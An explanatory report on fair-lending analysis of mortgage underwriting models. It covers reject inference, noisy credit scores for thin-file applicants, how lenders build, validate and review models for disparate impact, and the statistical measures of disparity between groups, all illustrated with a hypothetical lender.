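HMDA data don't show whether borrowers repaid their loans, so Lee and Floridi trained five types of algorithm to predict the lender's decision instead, using 50,000 approvals and 50,000 refusals. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues revisited the approach with 2021 data in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), although they call the data in this sector "fundamentally compromised".

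This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, which is what both papers do, but it would be a bad way to build an underwriting model. The hypothetical lender refused all 700 people in the 20% band. A model trained on its decisions would refuse them too and score 100% for accuracy. If underwriters had corrected credit-report errors only for white applicants, the model would be trained on the resulting approvals and refusals as correct answers, and a stronger algorithm would reproduce them more exactly.

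### The outcomes a lender never sees

Training on repayment avoids copying past decisions directly, but a lender sees repayment only for the people it approved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It was extreme at LendingClub, an online lender that made personal loans. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyzes 390,644 applications from 2012, of which LendingClub rejected 337,277, or 86%. The rejected applications are also hard to compare with the approved ones, because the rejected file lists the amount requested, while the approved file can list a smaller amount that staff set later.

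In the running example, suppose the 20% band mixes 280 people with a default risk of 5% and 420 with a risk of 30%. They would produce 14 and 126 defaults, or 140 out of 700, so the lender's 20% estimate for the band is correct. But the lender never lends to anyone in the band, so it cannot learn that 280 of them are much safer than the rest. If these safer applicants make up the same share of the band in each group, 200 are in group B and 80 in group A. That is 20% of all B's applicants but only 8% of A's, so the lender's lack of information harms group B more.

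Missing outcomes can hide both overestimates and underestimates of risk. Lee and Floridi argue that past discrimination may lead a lender to overestimate the risk of Black applicants, because the good applicants it turned away left no record of repayment. They add that a lender could underestimate the risk if, for example, discrimination at work makes some incomes less stable and the data do not measure stability.

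Fairness tests have the same limitation. A lender could find equal default rates among its approved borrowers in both groups and still not know whom it wrongly refused. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues that developers should at least measure fairness on the population the model will score, not only on the one used to train it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows mathematically that simple fixes do not guarantee fairness when outcomes exist only for approved applicants.

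### Reject inference

Reject inference is the practice of estimating how refused applicants would have performed, so that the lender can use them in training or testing. Most studies have tested it on borrowers whom a lender had already approved, which doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for refused applicants. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, a company making very small loans in Spain, which had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally refuse. Among the randomly approved applicants, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers Monedo had approved in the usual way. Three of the paper's five authors worked for Monedo at the time.

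The researchers trained models using different ways of handling the refused applicants and tested each model on the random sample. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer (0.5 for guessing).

| Treatment of refused applicants | How it works | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Train on approved borrowers only | 0.798 |
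| Call them all bad | Record every refused applicant as a defaulter | 0.668 |
| Label by score | Use the existing model's estimate to call each one good or bad | 0.803 |
| Parceling | Sort them into score bands and assume a default rate for each band | 0.804 |
| Heckman model | Model the approval decision and repayment together | 0.803 |
| Reweighting | Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused ones | 0.804 |
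| Self-learning | Label only the refused applicants whose outcome looks clearest | 0.817 |

Labeling every refused applicant as a defaulter gave far worse results than leaving them out. Most of the other methods barely helped, and the researchers' own method performed best.

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success using refused applicants to test a model than to train it. In a simulation, testing a model only on approved borrowers predicted a default rate of about 1% among the people it accepted, when the true rate was 21%. For loans averaging $375, they estimated that better training was worth about $3 per loan and better testing about $29.

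The training methods would probably help mortgage lenders less than they helped Monedo. In the simulation, self-learning improved the model only when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants, though that threshold depends on how many applicants are good risks. In the 2011 mortgage data that Lee and Floridi used, lenders approved about 76% of applicants.

### Why reject inference can fail

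If the recorded data fully explain past refusals, an approved borrower can stand in for a refused applicant with the same file, but often the data don't explain them fully. An underwriter may have refused someone because of a doubtful explanation for a gap in employment, and the training data don't record that reason. The refused applicant is then riskier than the approved borrower, or safer if the underwriter's doubts came from prejudice.

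Statisticians have a remedy for this, but it requires a variable that predicts repayment and played no part in the approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, argues that a competent lender has no such variable, because its scorecard already uses the facts that help predict default, and the facts it omits usually predict nothing.

Bücker reanalyzed a German bank's records that an earlier team, including Bücker, had studied. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The earlier team had relied on the number of months at the current address. That variable had almost no effect on acceptance, as the method requires, but it also barely predicted repayment. The data were consistent with good risks having anywhere from 1.6 to 630,000 times the odds of acceptance that bad risks had, a range too wide for the estimate to be useful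 as a correction.

Hard score floors make the problem worse. Among LendingClub's 2014 applications, Bücker found no funded loan with a credit score below 662, while two-thirds of the declined applicants had lower scores. Reweighting doesn't help below the floor, because the lender has no borrowers with those scores to give more weight to.

Some versions of reject inference are circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business loans in Malaysia, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 refused ones, found that it rated most of them as risky, and took this as validation. But nobody observed whether they would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model's ratings mostly match the original refusals. FICO's *New technique for reject inference enables better, easier reconstruction* describes a method that feeds "reasonable" past acceptances and refusals into the inference.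 This may well be efficient if those decisions were sound, but otherwise it brings back the problem of training on approvals.

These methods have a place in fairness work. Women's World Banking's *Reject Inference Report* (2024) promotes them as a way to find women whom lenders wrongly refused, and advises choosing a method based on why the refusals happened. The advice is sensible, but to follow it a lender must know fairly well why it refused applicants.

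### Thin files and noisy scores

Lenders know too little about people with thin files, as well as about applicants they have refused. Someone with one credit card and a two-year history has a thin file, and a score based on it may be far from that person's true risk. With so little information, the lender falls back on the average risk for similar files. If that average is above the cut-off, the lender refuses even safe applicants because it can't distinguish them from the rest.

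Blattner and Nelson measured how much this matters in the US mortgage market. They combined TransUnion credit reports on 50 million people with property records, lender data and a marketing database, for 2009 to 2017. They treated a mortgage lender's credit inquiry as an application, and counted the application as refused if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. To get outcomes for refused applicants, they checked whether each person fell 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan, within 24 months. This is also a form of reject inference, but it uses applicants' real behavior after the refusal. It works less well for people who have no other debts.

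They tested how well an older score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted those outcomes. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. To find out why, they built their own models on about 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 variables from the credit reports. The gap barely changed when they gave each group a separate model or reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally.

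Differences in the credit files themselves explained more of the accuracy gap, 46% to 53%. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less informative for people with a serious past default. Most of the rest of the gap came from people with clean records, whose first default was harder to predict if they were poor or from a minority. Unstable incomes might explain this, though the evidence is only suggestive.

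A second part of the study estimated the effect on approvals. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, regulators examine whether banks serve their whole community, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. The extra loans go to borrowers at the edge of approval, so dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives an estimate of those borrowers' default rate. The rate was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. From these figures and others, Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants.

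If minority applicants' credit scores were as precise as everyone else's, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase would come from approving people whom lenders now refuse by mistake. For low-income applicants, the rise would be only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also show that some applicants are bad risks.

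The 8-point estimate is less certain than the finding about thin files. The researchers inferred race from names and addresses, and they counted people who gave up looking for a mortgage as refused. Their model also assumes that the lender knows how noisy each group's scores are and adjusts for it, which a real lender could not lawfully do by race. The estimate describes the effect of having perfectly equal information about each group, but the researchers don't identify any data that would provide it.

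### Reweighting and relabeling

Reweighting makes some past borrowers count for more in training. It takes almost no extra work, but it achieved little in Blattner and Nelson's models or on Monedo's data. The legal risk depends on how the lender sets the weights. A lender can give more weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants without using race. Weights based on race use a protected characteristic in development, even if the finished model doesn't use it, and the 2026 commentary to Regulation B makes that harder to defend when the purpose is to help one group.

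Relabeling changes recorded outcomes that the developer believes discrimination has distorted. Samad and colleagues warn that it can be subjective and hard to do. It makes some sense when the model predicts approval, since a past refusal may have been wrong, but much less when the model predicts repayment. Recording a real default as a repaid loan would make the model underestimate risk for similar applicants, and some of them would then get loans they couldn't repay. Relabeling by race would also expose the lender to a disparate-treatment claim.

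### Rent, cash-flow and other new data

Better data address the cause that Blattner and Nelson identified. Rent records can show that a person pays regularly when the credit file doesn't, and bank statements show how steady the person's income is and how much money is left at the end of each month. As Kumar and colleagues report, the Federal Trade Commission acknowledged in 2016 that alternative scores could help people who pay their rent on time but have no credit history. If rent records could separate the 280 safer people in the example from the other 420, the lender could consider approving those 280 without lending to the whole band.

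But more data don't always help. Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records from a specialist credit bureau to their models, and the accuracy gap between groups did not shrink. Their explanation is that payday borrowers tend to be behind on ordinary debts too, so the new records mostly repeat the credit report. Rent and cash-flow data could do better because they also record good behavior, but that would have to be tested.

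The direct costs are modest because mortgage lenders already collect bank statements to verify savings. Turning the statements into reliable variables takes more work. Rent histories are useful only for applicants who have them, and late rent payments will count against some people who previously had no record.

The legal risk varies with the type of data. Rent is a regular housing payment, so a lender can easily explain its connection to a mortgage, provided it applies the same rule to everyone. Education is harder to defend. The online lender Upstart used educational data in its model, and in 2017 the CFPB gave it a letter promising not to take enforcement action. Kumar and colleagues report that several Democratic senators then argued that such data could lead to discrimination against minorities. They also report that advocacy groups complained that the CFPB had not tried to replicate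 Upstart's own fair-lending analysis. Before using any new variable of this kind, a lender would need to check whether it is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

### Lending to a few refused applicants

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to lend to some of them. Blattner suggested this in an article from Stanford's business school and said that some financial technology companies already do it. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested the idea on three loan datasets. Approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show, at almost no cost, how badly selective data had distorted a model. They also found that a lender judging by accuracy alone would not experiment, even though experimenting improved the quality of its refusals.

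Trying this with mortgages is much more expensive. If the hypothetical lender approved 5% of the 700 people at random, it would make 35 loans and expect 7 defaults. If each loan were for $320,000 and each default cost 40% of that, the loss rate Blattner and Nelson assumed, the lender would lose about $900,000 before counting interest, compared with $90,000 on 35 loans from the 2% band. It would have only 7 defaults to study, and unless it had recorded some fact that distinguishes the safer applicants, it would only confirm that the band's default rate averages 20%. A very large lender could get a useful answer, but a small one probably couldn't.

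Borrowers also face a risk, since a family that defaults may lose its home. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith finding that each borrower can repay, so the lottery could include only refused applicants who pass that test. The lender would probably also have to keep the loans rather than sell them, because buyers such as Fannie Mae have their own standards.

A lottery open to all such applicants treats every group alike. Lee and Floridi propose instead that lenders who believe their data overstate the risk of Black borrowers should market and lend to more of them, and so collect better data. This more targeted approach would produce information faster where lenders have the least. But choosing borrowers by race is disparate treatment, and since July 2026 a for-profit lender can no longer run a race-based special purpose credit program under ECOA.

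A lender can gather evidence more cheaply from its own history. If it once relaxed a minimum score or an overlay, it can compare the borrowers who qualified only under the looser rule with those who would have qualified anyway, much as Blattner and Nelson did with bank examinations. The lender can learn from this about people just beyond its present cut-off, but much less about those far beyond it.

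## Building and reviewing the model: the sequence lenders follow

Once a lender has chosen an outcome to predict, a sample of past loans and a list of candidate variables, its developers fit the underwriting model and check how well it predicts. Other staff then rate how risky the model is, review its variables, test it for disparate impact, look for less discriminatory alternatives and write a memo justifying any disparity that remains. Finally, an executive decides whether to use the model. The order varies, and a bad test result can send the model back to the developers. A lender that relies entirely on Desktop Underwriter skips most of this work, because Fannie Mae built that model.

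Banks call the staff who build and use a model the first line, and the separate staff who check its risks and legality the second line. Most of what outsiders know about how the two divide the fair-lending work comes from one study, *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). It draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organizations. The interviews covered lending in general, so some details may differ for mortgages.

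### From logistic regression to score points

A scorecard is a table that assigns points to each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Developers usually derive the points from a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of default. The odds are the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment, so a 2% risk means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The general form is:

ln(odds of default) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

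Each x is a fact about the applicant, and the computer picks the α and β values that best fit past loans. Suppose a lender's regression came out as:

ln(odds of default) = −6.5 + 0.03 × debt-to-income + 0.015 × loan-to-value + 0.9 × late payment

The two ratios are in percent, and the last variable is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and 0 otherwise. The applicant for the $320,000 loan has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, a loan-to-value ratio of 80%, and no late payments, so the formula gives −6.5 + 1.2 + 1.2 = −4.1. That means the odds of default are about 1 to 60, a risk of 1.6%.

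To turn this into points, the lender picks a scale, for example one where a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1 in favor of repayment and every 20 points doubles those odds. One unit on the logarithmic scale is then worth 20 ÷ ln 2, or 28.9 points, and the applicant scores 600 + 28.9 × (4.1 − ln 30) = 620. A recent late payment would lower the score by 0.9 × 28.9 = 26 points, to 594, and raise the risk to 3.9%. A cut-off at 5% risk corresponds to 587 points, so the lender would approve the applicant with or without the late payment.

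A scorecard is easy to read but rigid. The late payment takes 26 points off the score whether the applicant has large savings or none, unless the developer adds a special term for the combination. Decision trees handle combinations more naturally. A tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns the same risk to everyone who ends up in the same group. *The Input Fallacy*, by the law professor Gillis (2022), shows a tree built on simulated data that predicts an 80% default risk for people who obtained mortgage insurance but had debt-to-income ratios above 75%.

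A single decision tree is too crude for lending. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions. The result is often more accurate than a scorecard but much harder to explain to an applicant or reviewer.

More flexible models also tend to produce a wider spread of risk estimates. Gillis compared a simple regression using four variables with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, using about 40. The forest's estimates varied more widely, so some people whom the simple model placed near the average would get cheaper loans, while others would pay more or be refused. Because the models differed in both variables and method, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the wider spread.

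### Validation with AUC and KS

The developers next test the model on loans they held back from training, preferably including some from a later period. The two usual measures are AUC and KS. AUC measures how well the model ranks defaulters as riskier than repayers. KS (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) is the largest gap, at any risk cutoff, between the share of defaulters above the cutoff and the share of repayers above it.

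If all 2,000 of the hypothetical lender's applicants had received loans, they could serve as a test sample. About 166 would default, including 140 from the 20% band. That band would therefore contain 84% of the defaulters and 31% of the repayers (560 of 1,834). The KS is the difference between the unrounded shares, 0.54, and the AUC is 0.77, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give a KS of about 0, and a perfect model would score 1 on both measures.

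Neither AUC nor KS measures calibration. If the model had predicted default rates of 4% and 40% for the two bands, both would be the same, but the lender would expect twice as many defaults as it got. It might then set its prices too high or refuse people it could profitably approve. A lender therefore also has to compare predicted and actual default rates, and should do so for each group as well as overall.

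### What the 2026 guidance on model risk covers

On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators, which are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the version for banks it supervises.

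The new guidance is not binding. The agencies wrote that they will not criticize a bank for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't addressed to independent mortgage companies such as Rocket Mortgage, because they are not banks.

For the banks it does cover, the guidance describes sound practice:

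- Developers state the model's purpose and test it in proportion to its complexity and importance.
- Experts who are independent enough to be objective, and senior enough to force changes, challenge the developers' choices.
- The bank normally validates a model before first using it, then keeps comparing its predictions with what happened.
- The bank keeps an inventory of its models and documents them. It also validates models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

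The agencies care more about how rigorous a validation is than about which part of the bank the validators work in. A bank can therefore follow the guidance without a separate second line of defense, as long as the reviewers are capable and objective.

The guidance covers scorecards and boosted trees but not fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A minimum credit score that a lender adds as an overlay would therefore probably fall outside this kind of review, even though it can lead to as many refusals as a model. The agencies also excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new. In the bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, cites a Reuters report that examiners already raise AI in every bank examination,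 asking about vendors, customer data and human oversight.

This guidance is poorly suited to finding discrimination. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and the parts on development, validation and governance don't mention fair lending. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance. A model that accurately predicts default can satisfy every item on the list above and still produce a large disparity.

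### Rating the model's risk

Under the guidance, a bank decides how closely to review a model based on its purpose and how much business depends on it. Lenders also rate models for fair-lending risk, and the two ratings can differ. A model for a small down-payment assistance program might have little effect on a bank's finances but determine which families get help.

The lenders that Black and colleagues studied commonly sorted models by fair-lending risk before testing them. One specialist's rule was that the closer a model is to the consumer, the higher the risk. Underwriting and pricing models therefore got the deepest review, usually including a disparate-impact test, and other models got a lighter one.

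### Reviewing the variables

Reviewers first check the list of variables for protected characteristics, then ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection with repaying a loan. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists. Developers may not use red variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. For example, race would be red, the type of phone an applicant uses might be yellow, and the debt-to-income ratio would be green.

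Lenders then run statistical proxy tests. The simplest measures how strongly a variable correlates with race or sex, but it flags too many variables, because income, savings and credit history all correlate with race in the United States. A more informative test checks whether the variable still predicts default within each group.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past borrowers from each of two groups, with default rates of 4% and 8%. A variable it is considering is present for 200 people in the first group and 800 in the second, and is unrelated to default within either group. Across the whole sample, people with the variable default 7.2% of the time and people without it 4.8%. The variable predicts default only because it indicates which group someone probably belongs to. A lender that discovered this and kept the variable would have trouble denying that it intentionally used a proxy for group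 membership, which is illegal even under the 2026 version of Regulation B.

Few real variables serve only as proxies for a protected characteristic or only as predictors of default. ZIP codes are the standard example of a proxy for race, but Gillis points out that they also help predict default because housing markets differ by location. A reviewer usually can't separate the two roles cleanly. Bartlett and coauthors, whose proposal Gillis discusses, would split each variable into a part that predicts creditworthiness and a remainder, and ban the variable if the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic. Gillis doubts that even ordinary credit variables would pass this test. In 2019 HUD proposed letting lenders defend a model by showing that it contained no close proxies, but it dropped the provision from the 2020 rule.

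### Gillis's "input fallacy"

All these reviews control the model's inputs. Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling the inputs also controls the outputs, and tests the idea with a simulated lender.

The simulation uses about 3,000 Boston mortgage applications from 1990, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had supplemented with details of the applicants' finances, jobs and properties. The records don't show who repaid, so Gillis fitted a model of which applications lenders had approved, scaled it to match published default rates, and used the resulting probabilities to simulate defaults. The hypothetical lender trained a random forest on 2,000 applicants and applied it to 2,000 others.

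Gillis first tested whether the remaining variables could predict characteristics that a lender had removed. Those variables predicted whether an applicant was older or younger than the area's median age with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.90. Ordinary application data also identified Black applicants more accurately than ZIP codes did, so a lender that excludes ZIP codes but keeps everything else may have removed the weaker proxy.

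Gillis then removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants narrowed but did not close. It narrowed partly because a model with fewer variables makes more similar predictions for everyone. Limiting the model to a few traditional variables, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, made its predictions less accurate. That can hurt safe applicants who look risky on those measures.

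Leaving out race can even widen a gap. In another of Gillis's examples, ability is equally common in every group and able people default less, but the lender sees only who went to college. Discrimination in admissions has kept some able minority students out. A model without race gives a missing degree the same weight for everyone, so it overstates the risk of lending to them. Including race lets the model give the degree less weight for minority borrowers. It's unclear how often this matters in mortgage lending. When Blattner and Nelson gave each group its own model, the gap in accuracy barely changed. Gillis also questions whether a lender could legally include race for this purpose.

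The simulation derives its defaults from lenders' approval decisions, so its numbers are not reliable evidence of who actually repaid. It shows that the data could reveal someone's age, but not that a model used the data that way. A remaining gap doesn't prove discrimination either, because even the hypothetical lender's correct, group-blind estimates produce one. That also supports Gillis's main conclusion that removing protected characteristics and their proxies gives a lender no assurance about its outcomes. Lenders still have to remove most of them because the law forbids their use.

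Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes directly by running a lender's model on a common set of applicants, checking whether it treats similar people alike, and comparing its disparities with those of older methods. The CFPB tried something similar in 2020, when it required the online lender Upstart to report its model's accuracy by group and compare the model with other credit models. Since the CFPB's 2026 rule, the Fair Housing Act and state law have been the main legal reasons for a mortgage lender to test outcomes.

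### The disparate-impact test

Lenders test high-risk models with measures such as the adverse impact ratio, which is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. In their interviews, Black and colleagues found no standard method or threshold for these tests, which interviewees blamed partly on regulators' reluctance to set one. The tests mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other groups too. An engineer who wanted to go further found firms uninterested because regulators seemed satisfied.

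Some reviews are much easier to pass than others. One lawyer's institution compared the model's predictions for each group with that group's past default rate, and rated the fair-lending risk low if the model didn't worsen the difference. The hypothetical lender would pass despite its large approval gap, because its estimates are correct for both groups. Another lawyer's firm often ran no statistical test on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change.

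Mortgage lenders can run these tests on the race and sex that applicants report. Other lenders usually rely on estimates based on surnames and addresses, a method the industry adopted widely after the CFPB described it in a 2014 paper.

### The firewall between builders and testers

At many firms, only the second line can see applicants' race and sex, to prevent disparate treatment. Developers who don't have the data can't build race into the model, and the lender can prove it.

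At some of the firms that Black and colleagues describe, developers can't see the test results either. One engineer recalled that the second line would tell developers to change a model without explaining what was wrong, and the two sides then went back and forth. A developer could perhaps guess which variable to remove from a ten-variable scorecard, but with hundreds of variables and boosted trees, guessing is slow and may never lead to a good alternative. Another engineer wanted developers to consider fairness while building the model, made little progress, and cited this as one reason for leaving the company.

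Some firms compromise. In one approach, the first line finishes its most accurate model and formally closes that work before testing for disparities. Another institution gives developers an automatic "bias estimator", which reports some results without showing anyone's race. The institution limits how often developers can run the tool, because someone who tried 150 versions could infer a good deal about the demographics from the results.

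The cap shows how hard it is to separate the two legal risks. Each run of the estimator helps developers reduce the disparity but also makes it easier to argue that they chose the model because of race. The word "advantaging" in the new Regulation B commentary probably gives cautious lawyers another reason to enforce the wall strictly. This does more than inconvenience the lender, because the developers know best which changes would preserve the model's accuracy.

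### How much accuracy a lender will give up

When a model fails the test, many lenders look for an alternative. Most of those in the study removed one variable at a time and refitted the model, while a few built thousands of candidates and picked the least disparate one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's. Both methods require someone to decide how much performance the lender can lose.

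Black and colleagues found that firms almost always decided case by case how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model, through arguments between the staff responsible for accuracy and the staff responsible for fair lending. One specialist called this "the source of half of my misery in life". Some firms measured the loss with AUC, some with KS, and others in forecast dollars. Many would accept almost no loss. One interviewee described modelers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 because their own model had a KS of 0.50, and another had heard developers call a difference of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful.

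That second claim can't be right for a sample of ordinary size. The 166 defaulters and 1,834 repayers in the earlier example form about 304,000 pairs, so swapping the order of one pair changes the AUC by 0.000003.

Even a large change in AUC may cost the lender nothing. Suppose a new model could split the 20% band into 280 people with a 5% risk and 420 with a 30% risk, raising the AUC from 0.77 to 0.82. A lender with a 3% cut-off would still approve the same 1,300 people and have the same defaults, because the new model changes only the order of applicants the lender refuses. The lender would also lose nothing by going back to the old model. But a much smaller loss of accuracy near the cut-off could be expensive, so forecast defaults and profits at the lender's actual cut-off are a better basis for the argument than AUC or KS.

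Two interviewees also complained of a double standard. One said that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they rebuild it, but won't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. The cases differ somewhat, because lenders tolerate the decline to delay the expense of rebuilding. But a lender that tolerates such a decline for months can hardly argue that a loss of the same size threatens its safety.

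A zero-loss policy is harder to defend for mortgages than for credit cards because it fits HUD's rule less closely than it fit the "as well" test in the old Regulation B commentary.

### The justification memo and the decision

If a disparity remains, the lender writes a memo or slide deck, often with regulators in mind. One specialist told Black and colleagues that the document describes the model, lists the variables, reports performance and test results, and states whether the lender found any viable alternative and, if so, why the lender didn't adopt it. Typical justifications are that the alternative would reduce profits, that other lenders use the same practice, or that the groups' past default rates differ.

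An executive on the business side then makes the decision, and the fair-lending staff only advise. The executive may reject a less discriminatory alternative as too expensive if the business accepts the legal risk. One lawyer did not think lenders were obliged to make unprofitable decisions. Several interviewees found the arrangement frustrating, and some resorted to personal appeals, such as asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

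A good memo would let a later reviewer see which alternatives the executive turned down and what the lender would have given up by adopting them. But a lender can also write the memo to make the decision look inevitable. One engineer who had also been a regulator saw a large difference between firms that wanted to find alternatives and firms that wanted to show they had looked.

### Why lenders do this work

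Interviewees said lenders do fair-lending work mainly because of examinations, and less because of private lawsuits. In an examination, regulators inspect a lender's records whether or not anyone has complained. A lawyer whose institution went through examinations "all the time" said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Staff also used news of other lenders' settlements to win arguments with colleagues. One lawyer warned that testing when the law doesn't require it can add to a firm's legal risk, presumably because the results could be used against the firm.

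Some firms took the vagueness of regulators' expectations as permission to try better methods, including one that used demographic data only to compare finished models. Others responded by doing as little as they thought an examiner would accept.

The study is the best available account of these programs, but interviews with 35 people, recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common each practice is. Black and colleagues interviewed no one from a small lender or a state regulator, and they acknowledge that people may have described their employers' work too favorably or left out sensitive details. The most important limitation is that the interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B. If lenders ran these programs mainly because of examinations, they may have cut back as federal examiners' priorities changed, but no comparable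 study has yet been done to check.

### Who acts at each stage

The table gives the sequence for a lender with separate first and second lines. Smaller lenders may combine several of these roles or hire consultants for them.

| Stage | Who acts | Fairness intervention that fits there |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the scorecard or trees | First line | Use data that describe thin-file applicants better, and check that the outcome doesn't mislead about some borrowers |
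| Validate with AUC and KS | First line, then independent reviewers | Compare accuracy and calibration by group |
| Rate the model's risk | Second line | Require full testing of any model that affects approvals or prices, however small the program |
| Review variables | Second line | Remove protected characteristics the law bars, and variables that predict default only as proxies |
| Test for disparate impact | Second line, or a separate team in the first | Measure the gaps in approvals and prices that the model would produce |
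| Search for alternatives | Both lines, with limits on who sees race and sex | Compare candidate models on disparity and on expected losses at the lender's cut-off |
| Write the justification memo | Second line and lawyers | Record each rejected alternative and what it would have cost |
| Approve | Business executive | Adopt the alternative, or give written reasons for declining it |

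## Measuring disparities between groups

A lender has to measure a disparity before it can judge whether the disparity is justified. Analysts use several measures, and the same model can look acceptable on one and poor on another. The calculations here use the hypothetical lender, which approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

### Four measures applied to one lender

| Measure | Formula | Result for the hypothetical lender |
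|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | B's approval rate ÷ A's approval rate | 50% ÷ 80% = 0.625 |
| Standardized mean difference | (B's mean risk − A's mean risk) ÷ standard deviation of risk | (11% − 5.6%) ÷ 8.6% = 0.63 |
| Marginal effect of group membership | Average difference in predicted approval between B and A when the controls are the same | −30 points with no controls; 0 when the risk band is a control |
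| Approval gap among repayers | Share of A's repayers approved − share of B's repayers approved | 83% − 55% = 28 points |

The adverse impact ratio depends on the cut-off. In the example it is 0.625 at any cut-off between 2% and 20%, and 1 at any higher cut-off, because the lender then approves everyone. CRA's *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023), a guide from an economic consulting firm, therefore recommends plotting the ratio at every possible cut-off. It also warns that a model with a lower ratio may approve more members of the protected group. For example, a model that approved 60% of A and 50% of B would have a ratio of 0.83. One that approved 90% of A and 60% of B would have a ratio of 0.67, but would approve 100 more people in B.

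The standardized mean difference compares risk estimates directly, so it needs no cut-off. Group A's mean risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, and group B's is 11%. Dividing the difference of 5.4 percentage points by the standard deviation across all 2,000 applicants, 8.6 points, gives 0.63. Some analysts divide by the typical spread within each group instead, which gives 0.66. The measure can change even when the lender's decisions don't. If the model rated B's refused applicants at 30% instead of 20%, the result would rise from 0.63 to 0.85, but the lender would approve the same people.

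A marginal effect shows how much of the gap remains between applicants who are alike in other ways. The simplest version is a linear regression:

approval = α + γ × (member of group B) + β × controls

Approval is coded as 1 or 0, and γ is the marginal effect of group membership on approval. With a logistic regression, the analyst predicts each applicant's chance of approval twice, once as a member of each group, and averages the differences. The risk band fully explains the hypothetical lender's decisions, so adding it as a control changes the effect from −30 percentage points to zero.

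The gap among repayers compares how often a lender turns away people in each group who would have repaid. Of group A's 1,000 applicants, 944 would repay, with 784 in the 2% band and 160 in the 20% band. The lender approves the 784, or 83%. In group B, 890 would repay and the lender approves 490 of them, or 55%. Computer scientists call equality on this measure "equal opportunity", and Samad and colleagues list it among the most widely used standards.

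Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue that fair-lending practice has focused too narrowly on approval rates and prices, and should also consider how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. This goal makes sense because a safe borrower who is refused has a stronger complaint than a risky one. But if the hypothetical lender used only its own loans, it would appear to have approved 100% of the known repayers in both groups. It would need reject inference or outside credit records to find the 28-point gap.

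CRA also compares default rates among borrowers with similar scores. In its invented example, 55% of one group and 65% of the other default within the same score band. The model therefore underestimates risk for the second group, which CRA counts as a benefit to that group even if its adverse impact ratio is below 0.8. The error does increase the group's access to credit, but a family that borrows because the model underestimated its risk may lose its home. The hypothetical lender has no such error in either group but still has a large gap among repayers. Such conflicts between measures matter when a lender sets its cut-off.

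### Statistical and practical significance

A gap is statistically significant if it is too large to be a likely result of chance. For approval rates, the usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

z = gap ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n<sub>A</sub> + 1/n<sub>B</sub>)]

Here p is the overall approval rate, and the two n's are the numbers of applicants in each group. By convention, a z above about 2 is significant. The hypothetical lender's gap is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.021, so z is about 14.

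If the lender had received only 10 applications from each group and approved eight from A and five from B, the approval rates would still be 80% and 50%, but z would be 1.4. With samples this small, analysts prefer Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of distributing the approvals. Under this test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 35% of the time. At a very large lender, even a small gap can produce a large z. With 500,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 80% and 79.5%, z is above 6, although the adverse impact ratio is 0.994.

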